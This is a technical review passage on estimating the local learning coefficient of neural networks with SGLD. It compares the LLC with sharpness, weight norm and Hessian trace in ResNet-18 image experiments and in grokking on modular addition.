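When σ is small, the Gaussian noise that Neyshabur and colleagues use for expected sharpness raises the loss on average by about σ²/2 times the trace of the Hessian. Lau and colleagues point out that their LLC estimator has the same form as expected sharpness, with a Gibbs posterior in place of the Gaussian. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes the estimator in the same way.

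The change of distribution matters because a Gibbs posterior spreads farther in directions where the loss rises slowly. For a single weight with loss w² and no pull toward the minimum at zero, the posterior density is proportional to exp(−nβw²), a Gaussian with variance 1/(2nβ). The average loss is therefore 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives an estimate of 1/2. For the loss w⁴, integration by parts gives an average of 1/(4nβ), so the estimate is 1/4. Both estimates equal the true LLC for every value of nβ.

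Under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the expected loss is σ² for w² and 3σ⁴ for w⁴, so which loss is sharper depends on σ. At σ = 0.1 the values are 0.01 and 0.0003, and w² is sharper. When σ exceeds about 0.58, w⁴ is sharper.

### Rescaling the weights

Suppose we store the same weight in different units, with w = cu. The loss w² becomes c²u², but the model makes the same predictions. Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on u raises the loss by c²σ² on average, so c = 10 makes the minimum look a hundred times as sharp. The Gibbs posterior narrows by a factor of 10 in the new units, so the average loss under it stays at 1/(2nβ) and the LLC estimate stays at 1/2.

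ReLU rescaling has the same effect without any change of units. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) prove that it can turn any minimum with a nonzero Hessian into an equivalent one whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. Rescaling can therefore reverse which of two networks is sharper without changing either network's predictions.

A network with one hidden ReLU unit shows the size of the effect. Let p be the weight into the unit and q the weight out of it, and train on the single example x = 1, y = 1 with squared loss. For p > 0, the loss is (pq − 1)². If we ignore perturbations large enough to switch the unit off, expected sharpness at a minimum is σ²(p² + q²) + σ⁴. With σ = 0.1, this is 0.02 at p = q = 1 and 1.00 at p = 10, q = 0.1. The network computes the same function at both points, and the LLC is 1/2 at both.

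*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2019) modifies existing flatness measures to give them the same kind of invariance as the LLC.

Dinh and colleagues also consider the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays within a fixed tolerance. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and nonzero weights in both layers, they prove that this volume is infinite at every minimum, because the weights can be rescaled without limit. The LLC's definition avoids this problem by counting only weights inside a ball. The estimator needs the pull because without it the Gibbs posterior would have to spread a total probability of 1 over an infinite volume of almost equally good weights.

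### What the pull costs

The pull is itself a Gaussian in weight space with a fixed width, so it makes the estimate depend on the scale of the weights again. For the loss aw², the posterior variance falls from 1/(2nβa) to 1/(2nβa + γ), and the estimate becomes

λ̂ = nβa / (2nβa + γ)

This is close to 1/2 only if 2nβa is much larger than γ. The table uses γ = 100 and nβ = 1,000, which corresponds to about 9,100 training examples. The value for w⁴ with the pull comes from numerical integration.

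| Loss | True LLC | Estimate without the pull | Estimate with γ = 100 | Gaussian sharpness, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.476 | 0.01 |
| 0.01w² | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.0001 |
| w⁴ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.096 | 0.0003 |

With the pull, the shallow parabola 0.01w² gets a lower estimate than w⁴, although its true coefficient is twice as high. The estimates now rank the three losses in the same order as Gaussian sharpness does. The shallow parabola is w² rescaled with c = 0.1, so the estimate, unlike the LLC, changes under rescaling. Lowering γ to 1 would fix both problems, giving 0.476 for the shallow parabola and 0.247 for w⁴. More data would also fix them. At γ = 100, the estimate for the shallow parabola reaches 0.475 at about 1.3 million examples.

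For many weights, if the loss is quadratic near w\*, the contributions of the separate directions add up:

λ̂ = ½ Σ hᵢ / (hᵢ + γ/(nβ))

where the hᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. A direction with curvature far above γ/(nβ) adds almost 1/2, and a direction with curvature far below it adds almost nothing. When the pull is weak, the estimate is half the number of curved directions. When the pull is strong, it approaches nβ/(2γ) times the Hessian trace, which is nβ times the expected sharpness for small Gaussian noise with σ² = 1/γ. The estimator therefore turns into the older flatness measure as γ increases.

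A weak pull can also lower the estimate if training has not reached a minimum. Suppose the loss has slope b and no curvature in some direction. The sampler drifts downhill until the pull stops it, and the estimate for that direction is −(nβb)²/γ. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100, a slope of only 0.01 contributes −1, which cancels the contributions of two well-curved directions. Lau and colleagues report negative estimates when w\* is not near a local minimum, or when the sampler moves into a region of lower loss. A larger γ reduces the problem but makes the estimate less sensitive to the loss.

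### Networks that fit their training data exactly

The estimator uses the training loss, and for a large network the exact LLC of the training loss contains no information about generalization. Suppose a network with k outputs fits N training points exactly under squared loss. Its outputs on the training data form a vector of Nk numbers. Let J be the Jacobian of this vector, the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the weights. Suppose also that the outputs vary smoothly with the weights near w\* and that J has full rank Nk, which requires at least Nk weights.

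The implicit function theorem then allows a smooth change of coordinates near w\* in which the first Nk coordinates are the errors on the training data. The loss is the sum of their squares divided by N, and the remaining coordinates have no effect on it. Each error coordinate contributes 1/2 to the volume exponent, so

λ = Nk/2

For 50,000 images and ten outputs, this is 250,000. The value is the same for a network trained on correct labels and one that has memorized random labels, provided that both fit the data exactly and satisfy the rank condition. This result is consistent with Watanabe's theorems because they apply to a fixed model as the number of examples grows, so Nk eventually exceeds the number of weights and J can no longer have rank Nk.

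Any difference between the estimates for two such networks must therefore come from the curvature at a finite distance from w\* or from the sampler's settings. Such a difference may still predict generalization, but it would reflect a kind of flatness, not a difference in volume exponents.

Better sampling would not bring the estimate to Nk/2 at the standard β. That would require the loss to rise by (k/2) log N on average, which is 54 for the 50,000 images. By comparison, a network that outputs only zeros has a loss of 1 if the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The sampler would have to reach weights with a loss about 54 times as high, where the local coordinates in the derivation may no longer apply.

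Cross-entropy needs separate treatment because it reaches zero only as the outputs grow without limit. Still, one experiment by Lau and colleagues shows how far from w\* the sampler operates. They trained a ReLU network with 1.9 million weights on the 60,000 MNIST training digits until it misclassified fewer than 0.01% of them, and obtained LLC estimates of about 1,000. Dividing by nβ, which is about 5,450, gives an average rise in loss of 0.18. This is large for a network that makes almost no training errors, and far from the limit in which the LLC is defined, where the tolerated rise in loss goes to zero.

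### Tests against known values

Checking the estimator's accuracy requires networks with a known learning coefficient, and deep linear networks are the most realistic ones available. They have several layers of weights but no nonlinear units, so each computes the same function as a single matrix. Their loss is still highly degenerate because many combinations of layers multiply to the same matrix. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for their learning coefficient in terms of the layer widths and the rank of the product.

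Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, generated hundreds of such networks with random depths, widths and weights. They gave each weight matrix a 50% chance of having its rank reduced at random. They built each network's training set from random inputs, using the network's own outputs as labels, without noise. They set the pull to γ = 1 throughout and used only the last 10% of the SGLD steps for the estimate.

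| Approximate number of weights | Hidden layers | Layer widths | Training examples | Step size | SGLD steps | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 100,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 100,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1 million | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 1 million | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 99 |
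| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 1 million | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 1 million | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 54 |

The estimates matched the theoretical values well at every size. They remained accurate when the researchers started the sampler from weights found by SGD instead of the weights that had generated the data. This is good evidence that SGLD can recover a volume exponent in a space of 100 million dimensions. Some runs failed because the sampler became unstable. Aoyagi's formula, however, gives the global coefficient, while the estimates are for one randomly chosen optimum. Furman and Lau expected the two to be close but were not certain.

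The test is less informative about image classifiers, because the deep linear networks had plenty of data. Every row of the table has at least roughly five times as many target values (examples times outputs) as weights. A classifier with 10 million weights, 50,000 images and ten classes has only one target value for every 20 weights, so its exact training-loss LLC can be Nk/2. Furman and Lau also used these linear networks, for which they could compare each estimate with the right answer, to develop their advice on settings. They acknowledge that the estimator's accuracy for nonlinear networks is unknown and that determining it would take new mathematics.

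For a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, SGLD gave estimates that agreed with those from a slower sampler, which uses the whole training set at each step and corrects its numerical errors. This held for training sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. Using minibatches therefore did little harm in this case, but the agreement doesn't show that either estimate equals the LLC.

Furman and Lau also tested invariance by rescaling two layers of a small ReLU network over eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed constant apart from statistical error. They had to give the sampler a different step size for each layer, set by hand from the known rescaling factor, because otherwise it would have needed impractically small steps. Nobody knows such a factor when comparing two independently trained networks, so a practical sampler would have to learn the step sizes as it runs.

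### Sensitivity to the settings

Lau and colleagues found the step size to be the most important setting. A step that is too small keeps the sampler too close to w\* and makes the estimate too low, while one that is too large causes numerical errors that raise the estimate or make the sampler diverge. As a check, they compute how often a sampler with error correction would accept the proposed steps, and aim for 90% to 95%. They recommend a larger step when acceptance is too low, which must be a slip, since larger steps cause more numerical error. They also warn that even a slow upward drift in the recorded loss can mean a serious underestimate.

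*From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark of samplers, compared plain SGLD with a version that adapts each weight's step size by the RMSProp rule. It reports that the adaptive version gave more consistent curves across step sizes when applied to a transformer's attention heads. The adaptive version also failed visibly when the steps were too large, while plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates without warning. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) also found the adaptive version better on a deep linear network.

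The strength of the pull affects the estimate even when the sampler works properly. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports repeated LLC estimates for one trained model with only the sampler's settings changed. The estimates had a log-linear relationship with γ at several step sizes. The quadratic formula above would produce a similar pattern if the curvatures were spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, since each tenfold increase in γ would then remove about the same number of directions from the count. The true LLC does not depend on γ. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) accordingly treats the radius of the sampled region as a choice of scale, and only the length of the sampling run as something that should not affect the estimate.

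Researchers also depart from the theoretical β. Carroll and colleagues set nβ to 30 for small transformers trained on 153.6 million sequences, although the theoretical value, n/log n, is about 8 million. They looked for a range of step sizes over which the estimate hardly changes, then set nβ as high as that range allowed. At 22 of 25 checkpoints, the average loss differed by less than 2% between the early and late retained samples. A stricter standard test suggested that most runs were far from convergence, but Carroll and colleagues disregarded it because the trends it detected were too small to matter in practice.

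These choices make it hard to compare estimates between experiments. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003 across five experiments, with γ at either 1 or 5, after tuning for numerical stability. Within one experiment, researchers can use the same settings for every network, as Carroll and colleagues did, and accept that some runs will converge less well than others. Furman and Lau found that networks of different sizes need separate tuning, so this is harder in a pool like Jiang and colleagues', where depth and width vary. The sampler may be inaccurate for some networks if they all share the same settings, but if they are tuned separately, part of the difference between two estimates may come from the tuning.

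## ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10: the LLC under different training settings

In a paper published at the AISTATS conference in 2025, Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 to see how training settings affect an image classifier's LLC. They tracked the estimated LLC, test accuracy and training loss throughout training.

The experiments changed one training setting at a time. Momentum carries part of each update into the next. L2 regularization adds a multiple of the weights' squared norm to the training loss.

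| Setting varied | Values | Held fixed | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | Batch size 512 | 30,000 |
| Batch size | 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | Learning rate 0.01 | 100,000 |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 | Learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 |
| L2 strength, momentum 0.9 | 0, 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.075, 0.1 | Learning rate 0.0005, batch size 512 | 15,000 |
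| L2 strength, no momentum | The same six | Learning rate 0.001, batch size 512 | 50,000 |

The researchers ran the learning-rate and batch-size experiments first without momentum, then with a momentum of 0.9. They trained each configuration with five random seeds and estimated the LLC at 20 to 50 evenly spaced checkpoints per run. The whole project took 208 training runs.

For each set of training runs, the researchers tuned the sampler once and used the same settings for every network and checkpoint. They used a weak pull toward the trained weights (γ = 1) and ran the sampler for 2,000 to 3,000 steps, using only the last 10% for the estimate. They removed by hand the sampling runs that diverged or gave negative estimates, and they say these were too rare to change the curves.

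Runs with higher learning rates, smaller batches or higher momentum had higher test accuracy and a lower LLC. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so it was not enough on its own to distinguish the settings. Repeating the learning-rate and batch-size experiments with momentum led to very similar conclusions. Stronger L2 regularization was also associated with a lower LLC.

Nobody knows the true LLC of a ResNet-18, so Lau and colleagues cannot calibrate their estimates against it. They therefore compare only relative values between models with a shared context, such as networks that differ in batch size alone. They do not study how the training settings interact.

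### What the training settings already predict

Most of these networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so their test error is close to the generalization gap in error, which Jiang and colleagues tried to predict in their 2019 study. But the ResNet experiment provides much less evidence than that study. Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of the learning rate at 729 combinations of the other hyperparameters, while Lau and colleagues tested it at two. Lau and colleagues also did not report a rank correlation or compute a norm, margin or PAC-Bayes measure on the same networks.

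A rank correlation within one set of runs would not have done much to show that the LLC adds information beyond the training settings. If test accuracy rises consistently with the learning rate, the learning rate already ranks the networks correctly, and the LLC can at best match it. The same is true of batch size and momentum. To show that the LLC adds information, one would have to compare networks that the settings do not already rank. For example, one could check whether the network with the lowest LLC has the highest test accuracy among the five seeds trained with the same settings, or whether the LLC correctly ranks a network with a high learning rate against one with a small batch. The published plots allow neither comparison because they average over seeds and show each set of runs separately.

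The learning rate could also cause both changes without any link between the LLC and accuracy. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) illustrates this risk with two older measures, sharpness and the norm of the weights. To isolate the effect of the learning rate, the study trained fully connected networks on a small subset of CIFAR-10 without momentum or random batches. As the learning rate rose past a threshold, the final network's sharpness fell and the sum of the absolute values of its weights rose. If test accuracy had also risen, it would have correlated negatively with sharpness and positively with the norm, even if neither affected accuracy.

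Another problem is that training stopped after a fixed number of updates instead of at a fixed loss. The highest learning rate was 40 times the lowest, so some networks probably fitted the data more completely than others, even where their losses all look like zero on a plot. Cross-entropy flattens as it approaches zero. With two classes, its curvature with respect to the network's output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.9999 lowers the loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 and the curvature by about the same factor. A lower LLC estimate at a high learning rate may therefore partly reflect longer effective training. Jiang and colleagues stopped training every network at the same loss to avoid this kind of problem.

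The batch-size experiment fixed the number of updates, so networks with larger batches also processed much more data. Training made 32 passes through the training set with batches of 16 and about 2,000 with batches of 1,024.

The L2 result may also come from a mismatch between training and sampling. Training minimized the cross-entropy plus the penalty, but the sampler used the cross-entropy alone. Where the penalty keeps the weights from reaching a minimum of the cross-entropy, the cross-entropy still slopes downhill at the trained weights, which lowers the estimate. A stronger penalty can leave a steeper slope, so the estimate could fall even if the flatness around the weights did not change.

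### Whether the LLC adds anything to sharpness

Magnitude-aware sharpness, the best measure in the 2019 comparison, predicted the effects of learning rate and weight decay well and scored 0.570 for batch size. It might have ranked the ResNet-18 networks just as the LLC did. Without both measures for the same networks, we can't tell whether the LLC provides any information that sharpness doesn't.

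The sampler's settings make this a serious possibility. Suppose that the loss is quadratic near the trained weights, with curvature h in some direction. If we ignore the weak pull and the noise from minibatches, that direction contributes

½ · (1 − exp(−η · nβ · h · T))

to the estimate after T steps of size η. In the learning-rate experiment, η was 2 × 10⁻⁷ and T was 3,000. With the standard nβ of about 4,620 for 50,000 images, the exponent is −2.8h.

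| Curvature h | Contribution after 3,000 steps | Contribution at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.49 |

At equilibrium, all three directions contribute almost equally, as they should in an estimate of a volume exponent. After 3,000 steps, the two flatter ones contribute roughly in proportion to their curvature. If most of the estimate comes from such directions, it is close to 1.4 times the Hessian trace, an old measure of flatness. The calculation assumes a quadratic loss, which may not hold for real networks even at short distances. Still, it gives a reason to expect the LLC estimate and the Hessian trace to agree in experiments like this one.

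*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) derives a similar result for sampling within a tight neighborhood, with the trace of the Fisher information matrix in place of the Hessian trace. The paper also offers a way to isolate the part of the estimate that curvature does not explain. It computes the estimate twice from the same random draws, once with the actual loss and once with its quadratic approximation, and takes the difference. Applying this check to the ResNet-18 checkpoints could show whether higher-order flatness contributes to the result there.

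Besides sharpness, another competitor to the LLC is geometric complexity, which was proposed in *Why neural networks find simple solutions* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2022). Lau and colleagues say that their experiments parallel the ones in that paper. Geometric complexity measures how strongly a network's outputs respond to small changes in the input. It is the sum of the squared derivatives of all the outputs (before conversion to probabilities) with respect to all the inputs, averaged over the training examples. On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, higher learning rates and smaller batches again went with higher test accuracy and lower geometric complexity, although every network reached zero training loss. Geometric complexity, which perturbs the input instead of the weights, therefore succeeds on these two hyperparameters, as the LLC does.

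Also, a measure that predicts generalization when learning rate and batch size vary may not do so when other settings vary. When Dherin and colleagues varied the width of ResNet-18, the relationship between geometric complexity and test loss was U-shaped, so networks with lower complexity sometimes had higher test loss. The narrowest networks probably had high test loss because they could not fit the training data. The LLC experiment on ResNet-18 avoided this problem because it kept the architecture fixed.

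Dherin and colleagues also added geometric complexity to the training loss as a penalty. Test accuracy rose and complexity fell in both ResNet-18 and a smaller network trained on MNIST. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although the penalty may also have changed other properties of the networks.

### Entropy-SGD and natural gradient descent

The closest thing to such an intervention for the LLC is an experiment with entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to minimize the local free energy instead of the training loss alone. Lau and colleagues expected entropy-SGD to find weights with a lower LLC because the free energy includes the LLC. They trained the 1.9-million-weight MNIST network described earlier 80 times with each optimizer, always on the same data, and the LLC estimates were lower for entropy-SGD.

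This result is a useful check on the estimator, because an optimizer designed to reach low free energy should lower the LLC. The experiment reports no test accuracy, so it can't show whether the LLC predicts generalization. The estimates also varied very little among runs of the same optimizer. If the same is true of ResNet-18, comparing runs that differ only in their seed would require highly precise estimates.

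Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) compared SGD with natural gradient descent in *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD*. Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which lengthens the steps in directions that barely affect the predictions. They expected this to move the weights out of highly degenerate regions, where SGD tends to settle. They trained fully connected and small convolutional networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images.

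Natural gradient descent gave higher LLC estimates than SGD across a range of network sizes. The method adds a multiple of the identity matrix to the Fisher matrix before inverting it, and a large enough multiple turns it back into SGD. Reducing the multiple raised the LLC, as expected. Saghir and colleagues also trained a network with SGD until its LLC settled, then continued from the same weights with each optimizer. The LLC often rose after the switch to natural gradient descent, while under SGD it stayed level or rose more slowly.

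The LLC and the Hessian trace, a simple curvature measure, were both higher for natural gradient descent, but they did not always move together within a run. In one comparison the LLC leveled off while the trace kept falling, which suggests that the LLC estimate was not just a rescaled trace. The study did not test which of the two followed held-out performance more closely.

One control run shows why the choice of target matters. To check that larger steps alone did not explain the rise in the LLC, Saghir and colleagues raised the learning rate of SGD from 0.0001 to 0.01 partway through training. The LLC did not rise, but the training loss and the validation loss (the loss on held-out data) both fell sharply. So much of the improvement on held-out data could have come from a better fit to the training data, which a complexity measure is not supposed to predict.

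Saghir and colleagues also followed networks that trained for too long on Fashion-MNIST. The LLC, the Hessian trace and an estimate of the free energy all rose with the validation loss. They suggest that the free-energy estimate might indicate generalization without a test set. The evidence for this is weak, because any quantity that grows steadily with training time would also rise in that phase. The LLC again showed no advantage over the Hessian trace.

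### Later measurements on image models

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, estimated the LLC for larger image models trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The estimates were about 72 for ResNet-18, 74 for ResNet-34 and 160 for VGG16, an older convolutional network. They studied how far SGD moves the weights late in training, which they model as diffusion through a porous material. They compared the LLC estimates with this movement, not with test accuracy.

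On MNIST, a network's average LLC correlated strongly with the total displacement of its weights when batches were large and learning rates low. Displacement is closely related to distance from initialization, one of the norm-based measures that predicted generalization poorly in 2019 tests. A test of the LLC on image classifiers should therefore include that distance, to check whether the LLC is partly a proxy for it.

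In a separate experiment on a toy dataset of two interleaved crescents, Hennick and De Baerdemacker found that SGD solutions concentrate at low LLC values. They describe these solutions as generalizing better, but they base this on singular learning theory, not on a comparison of test errors.

*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) comes closer to the kind of test the LLC needs, although its subject is a new sharpness measure. It trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a range of hyperparameters and, on the same networks, computed Kendall's rank correlation between several measures and the gap between training and test loss. The new measure had the strongest correlation, but the comparison set its adjustable parameter to the value that gave the highest correlation. An LLC estimate would raise the same concern, because its step size, chain length and pull toward the trained weights can also change the ranking.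 A fair comparison would require choosing those settings before looking at the test results.

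## Modular addition: the LLC, weight norm and Hessian trace during grokking

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p, usually a prime. With p = 53, 30 + 40 gives 17. A network receives the two numbers and has to pick the answer from p possibilities. For p = 53 there are only 2,809 input pairs, so researchers can train on 40% of them and test on the rest.

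Networks often grok on this task. They fit the training pairs early but do badly on the held-out pairs, and their held-out accuracy rises sharply only after much more training. During the delay, the training loss is close to zero, so the test loss nearly equals the generalization gap. A measure that only reflects the fit to the training data therefore can't follow the test loss in this period, though it might have done so in the ResNet-18 experiments.

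The disadvantage is that each run provides only a few simple curves. The test loss rises while the network memorizes and falls when it generalizes, so any quantity that rises and falls at about the same times will match it. A useful test has to compare the LLC with quantities that are easier to compute. The weight norm is the obvious choice because most grokking experiments use weight decay, which reduces the norm.

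### Networks that memorize and networks that generalize

Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*, estimated the LLC of fully trained networks for a range of values of p. When the networks had learned modular addition, the estimates grew linearly with p and were within a factor of two of the theoretical values. Panickssery and Vaintrob also trained networks on random answers that stay the same when the two inputs are swapped. These answers have no other pattern, so a network can only memorize them. The estimates then grew roughly with p², and up to p = 25 they almost equaled the number of memorized answers, apart from a constant.

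The LLC therefore distinguishes memorization from generalization in this comparison. But the test resembles the 2017 comparison of true and random labels, where norm-based measures also succeeded, and many of those measures did badly in the larger study two years later. The two groups of networks also hardly overlapped in p. Panickssery and Vaintrob trusted the memorization results mainly for p between 5 and 25, and only the smallest primes in the other group fell in that range.

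A network can solve modular addition by representing each number as an angle on a circle, because adding angles wraps around just as modular addition does. Networks often learn several of these circular circuits at once. In Panickssery and Vaintrob's experiments at the largest p, the number of circuits ranged from 4 to 7, but the LLC estimates stayed within about 10% of each other. They argue that an effective dimension computed from Hessian eigenvalues would be either zero or proportional to the number of circuits. This suggests that the LLC measures something different from a count of curved directions. Since all of these networks generalize, the result doesn't show that the difference helps predict generalization.

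Panickssery and Vaintrob then estimated the LLC during training. The estimates followed the validation loss, even though they were computed from only the training data. To keep the sampler from moving toward lower loss, they adjusted the temperature and restricted the sampler to steps at right angles to the gradient. They warn that such estimates don't correspond to an exact theoretical value and are more sensitive to the sampler's settings than estimates at a minimum.

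A commenter on the post doubted that the LLC curve showed when the network began to generalize. The test loss rose for the first five checkpoints and then fell sharply, but the commenter could not find a matching turning point there. The LLC did start to rise faster, but the falling training loss could explain that.

### The weight norm follows the same curve

In a later informal experiment, the LLC, again estimated on the training data, matched the test loss better, following it closely throughout a run. In the online discussion, a commenter asked how well the L2 norm of the weights would predict the test loss. Another participant plotted the norm for a few similar runs, and the original experimenter then did the same. The plots looked much alike, and the experimenter concluded that the LLC and the norm measure basically the same thing in this setup, though not in every setup.

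This exchange leaves the LLC with no visible advantage over the weight norm in the experiment that seemed to support the LLC most directly. Computing the norm takes a single pass over the weights, while estimating the LLC takes hundreds or thousands of sampling steps at every checkpoint. Nobody reported either measure's correlation with the test loss, so one may follow it slightly better than the plots suggest. One participant also pointed out that a run on such a small problem contains so little information that many metrics might capture it.

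The match with the test loss may partly reflect the scale of the outputs, as with Cheng and colleagues' function norm. If a network has only memorized its training data, larger weights can raise its test loss without adding mistakes.

Singular learning theory gives no general reason for the LLC and the norm to agree. With a Gaussian prior of variance s² for each weight, the free energy of a small region around w\* is about

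nL(w\*) + λ(w\*) log n + ‖w\*‖²/(2s²) + other terms that do not grow with n

The LLC multiplies log n, while the norm is in a term that stays constant as n grows. Either can change without the other. For example, ReLU rescaling changes the norm but not the LLC. One participant in the discussion guessed that, in grokking experiments, the solution with the lower LLC just happens to have the smaller norm.

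Others in the discussion thought that a simple explanation based on regularization might be enough to account for grokking. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) gives a recent version of this explanation. Once a network fits its training data, its weights can change slightly in some directions without changing the training outputs. Weight decay removes the weight that memorization left in those directions, and the network begins to generalize.

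The paper tests this account on networks trained with different learning rules, some of which never grok. It measures the norm of the weights in the directions that do not affect the training outputs. Across nine configurations with three seeds each, this norm at the end of training separated the networks that generalized from those that did not, with no overlap. This is a harder test than following one curve over time, because the norm has to distinguish which of several trained networks will do well on new data.

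### Grokking while the norm rises

The ordinary norm is not a reliable guide to generalization either. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that networks trained with Adam on modular addition or subtraction without weight decay still grok, even though their norm rises continuously. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) also reports that without weight decay, the norm can rise after memorization without harming generalization.

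Even with weight decay, the norm can grow for part of the delay. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a stage after perfect training accuracy in which the loss gradient still pushes the norm up. Weight decay slows this growth by removing frequencies that the solution doesn't need. The norm falls only in the last stage, when the gradient is weak and test accuracy slowly approaches 100%.

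It is also unclear whether a falling norm causes generalization or follows from it. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) contrasts two explanations. In one, the norm must first reach a range that allows generalization. In the other, the network finds an efficient solution that generalizes, and weight decay can then shrink the norm without harming accuracy.

The LLC is most likely to outperform the weight norm as a predictor of generalization in the runs without weight decay. If the LLC fell with the test loss in those runs while the norm kept rising, the two could not be measuring the same thing.

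### The Hessian trace over 100 seeds

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues compared the LLC with the Hessian trace in *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (2026). They trained two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden units, each of which squares its input, using a squared loss and p = 53. They plotted averages over 100 random seeds.

Computing the whole Hessian H of a network with about 163,000 weights would be impractical, so Cullen and colleagues estimated its trace with the Hutchinson estimator. This method averages vᵀHv over random vectors v, and each term requires only the product of H with one vector. They used 100 vectors. For example, if H has diagonal entries 3 and 2 and off-diagonal entries of 1, the vector (1, 1) gives 7 and (1, −1) gives 3. The off-diagonal terms cancel in the average, which leaves the trace, 5.

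The LLC closely followed the validation loss. After the networks had fitted their training data, the LLC rose to a peak and then declined while validation accuracy improved sharply. The Hessian trace behaved almost the same way, also peaking before the networks generalized and falling during the transition. The two measures diverged only after training and validation accuracy had leveled off, when the LLC continued down to a plateau but the trace began to rise.

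Cullen and colleagues suggest that the network was still simplifying its internal representation in this last phase, while the directions that still mattered became sharper. They conclude that the trace is a useful substitute for the LLC during grokking but not a complete measure of complexity.

The late separation favors the LLC over the trace, because a rising trace would wrongly suggest that generalization was getting worse. However, the separation occurs when almost no test error is left to predict. During the transition, when test performance changes most, the trace does about as well as the LLC. The comparison leaves open whether the LLC would do better than the weight norm, because it doesn't include the norm and the runs used weight decay.

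The sampler's settings may explain both the agreement and the separation. Cullen and colleagues set nβ to 30 and the pull toward the trained weights to γ = 5. If the loss is quadratic near the trained weights, the formula given earlier for the estimate at equilibrium becomes

λ̂ = ½ Σ hᵢ / (hᵢ + 0.17)

where the hᵢ are the Hessian eigenvalues. The estimate will therefore follow the trace if most of it comes from directions with curvature far below 0.17, but not if sharper directions dominate.

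Suppose a network has 1,000 directions with a curvature of 0.1. The trace is 100 and the LLC estimate is about 188. If later training raises the curvature of 100 directions to 2 and flattens the other 900 completely, the trace doubles to 200 but the estimate falls to about 46. The same separation can therefore arise from curvature alone, without the more degenerate minima that distinguish singular learning theory from older accounts. The LLC estimate would still be more informative than the trace, because it depends on how many directions are curved as well as how sharply they curve.

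The averages over seeds also don't show whether the runs with the lowest LLC at a fixed time during the delay generalize soonest, which could be checked by comparing the 100 individual runs. If so, the LLC would carry information beyond the fact that all the networks go through similar stages.

### Flat networks that memorize

A curvature measure that tracks generalization within a run may not rank different runs correctly. In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) trained one- and two-layer transformers on modular addition with p = 97 and p = 113. Some runs used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which lowers the highest loss within a small distance of the current weights instead of the loss at those weights.

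None of the 180 runs that used SAM without weight decay generalized. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, alone or combined with SAM, 99% did. The networks that generalized were also much sharper. For the one-layer transformer with p = 113, the largest Hessian eigenvalue averaged 0.055 with weight decay alone, and the networks answered nearly all the held-out questions correctly. With the mildest SAM setting, the eigenvalue averaged 0.0007 and held-out accuracy was about 31%.

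Ranking by the largest eigenvalue would therefore put these two groups in the wrong order. Part of the reason may be that cross-entropy flattens as a network becomes more confident. SAM combined with weight decay made the networks grok up to four times sooner, so seeking flatness did help once weight decay favored generalization.

The norm did not separate the final networks perfectly either. Harwani also reports the eigenvalue divided by the squared norm. Dividing the average eigenvalue by the average of this ratio gives a weighted mean of the squared norms, about 4,380 for the runs with weight decay alone and 4,280 for the mildest SAM setting. At least one network that generalized must therefore have had a larger norm than one that memorized.

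Harwani's theoretical example allows an exact comparison of all three measures. Each input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. A memorizing network uses one ReLU unit for each training example, while a generalizing network uses four in total, one for each combination of the first two numbers. Both fit the training data exactly. A scale r multiplies the weights into each unit and divides the weight out of it, without changing the function.

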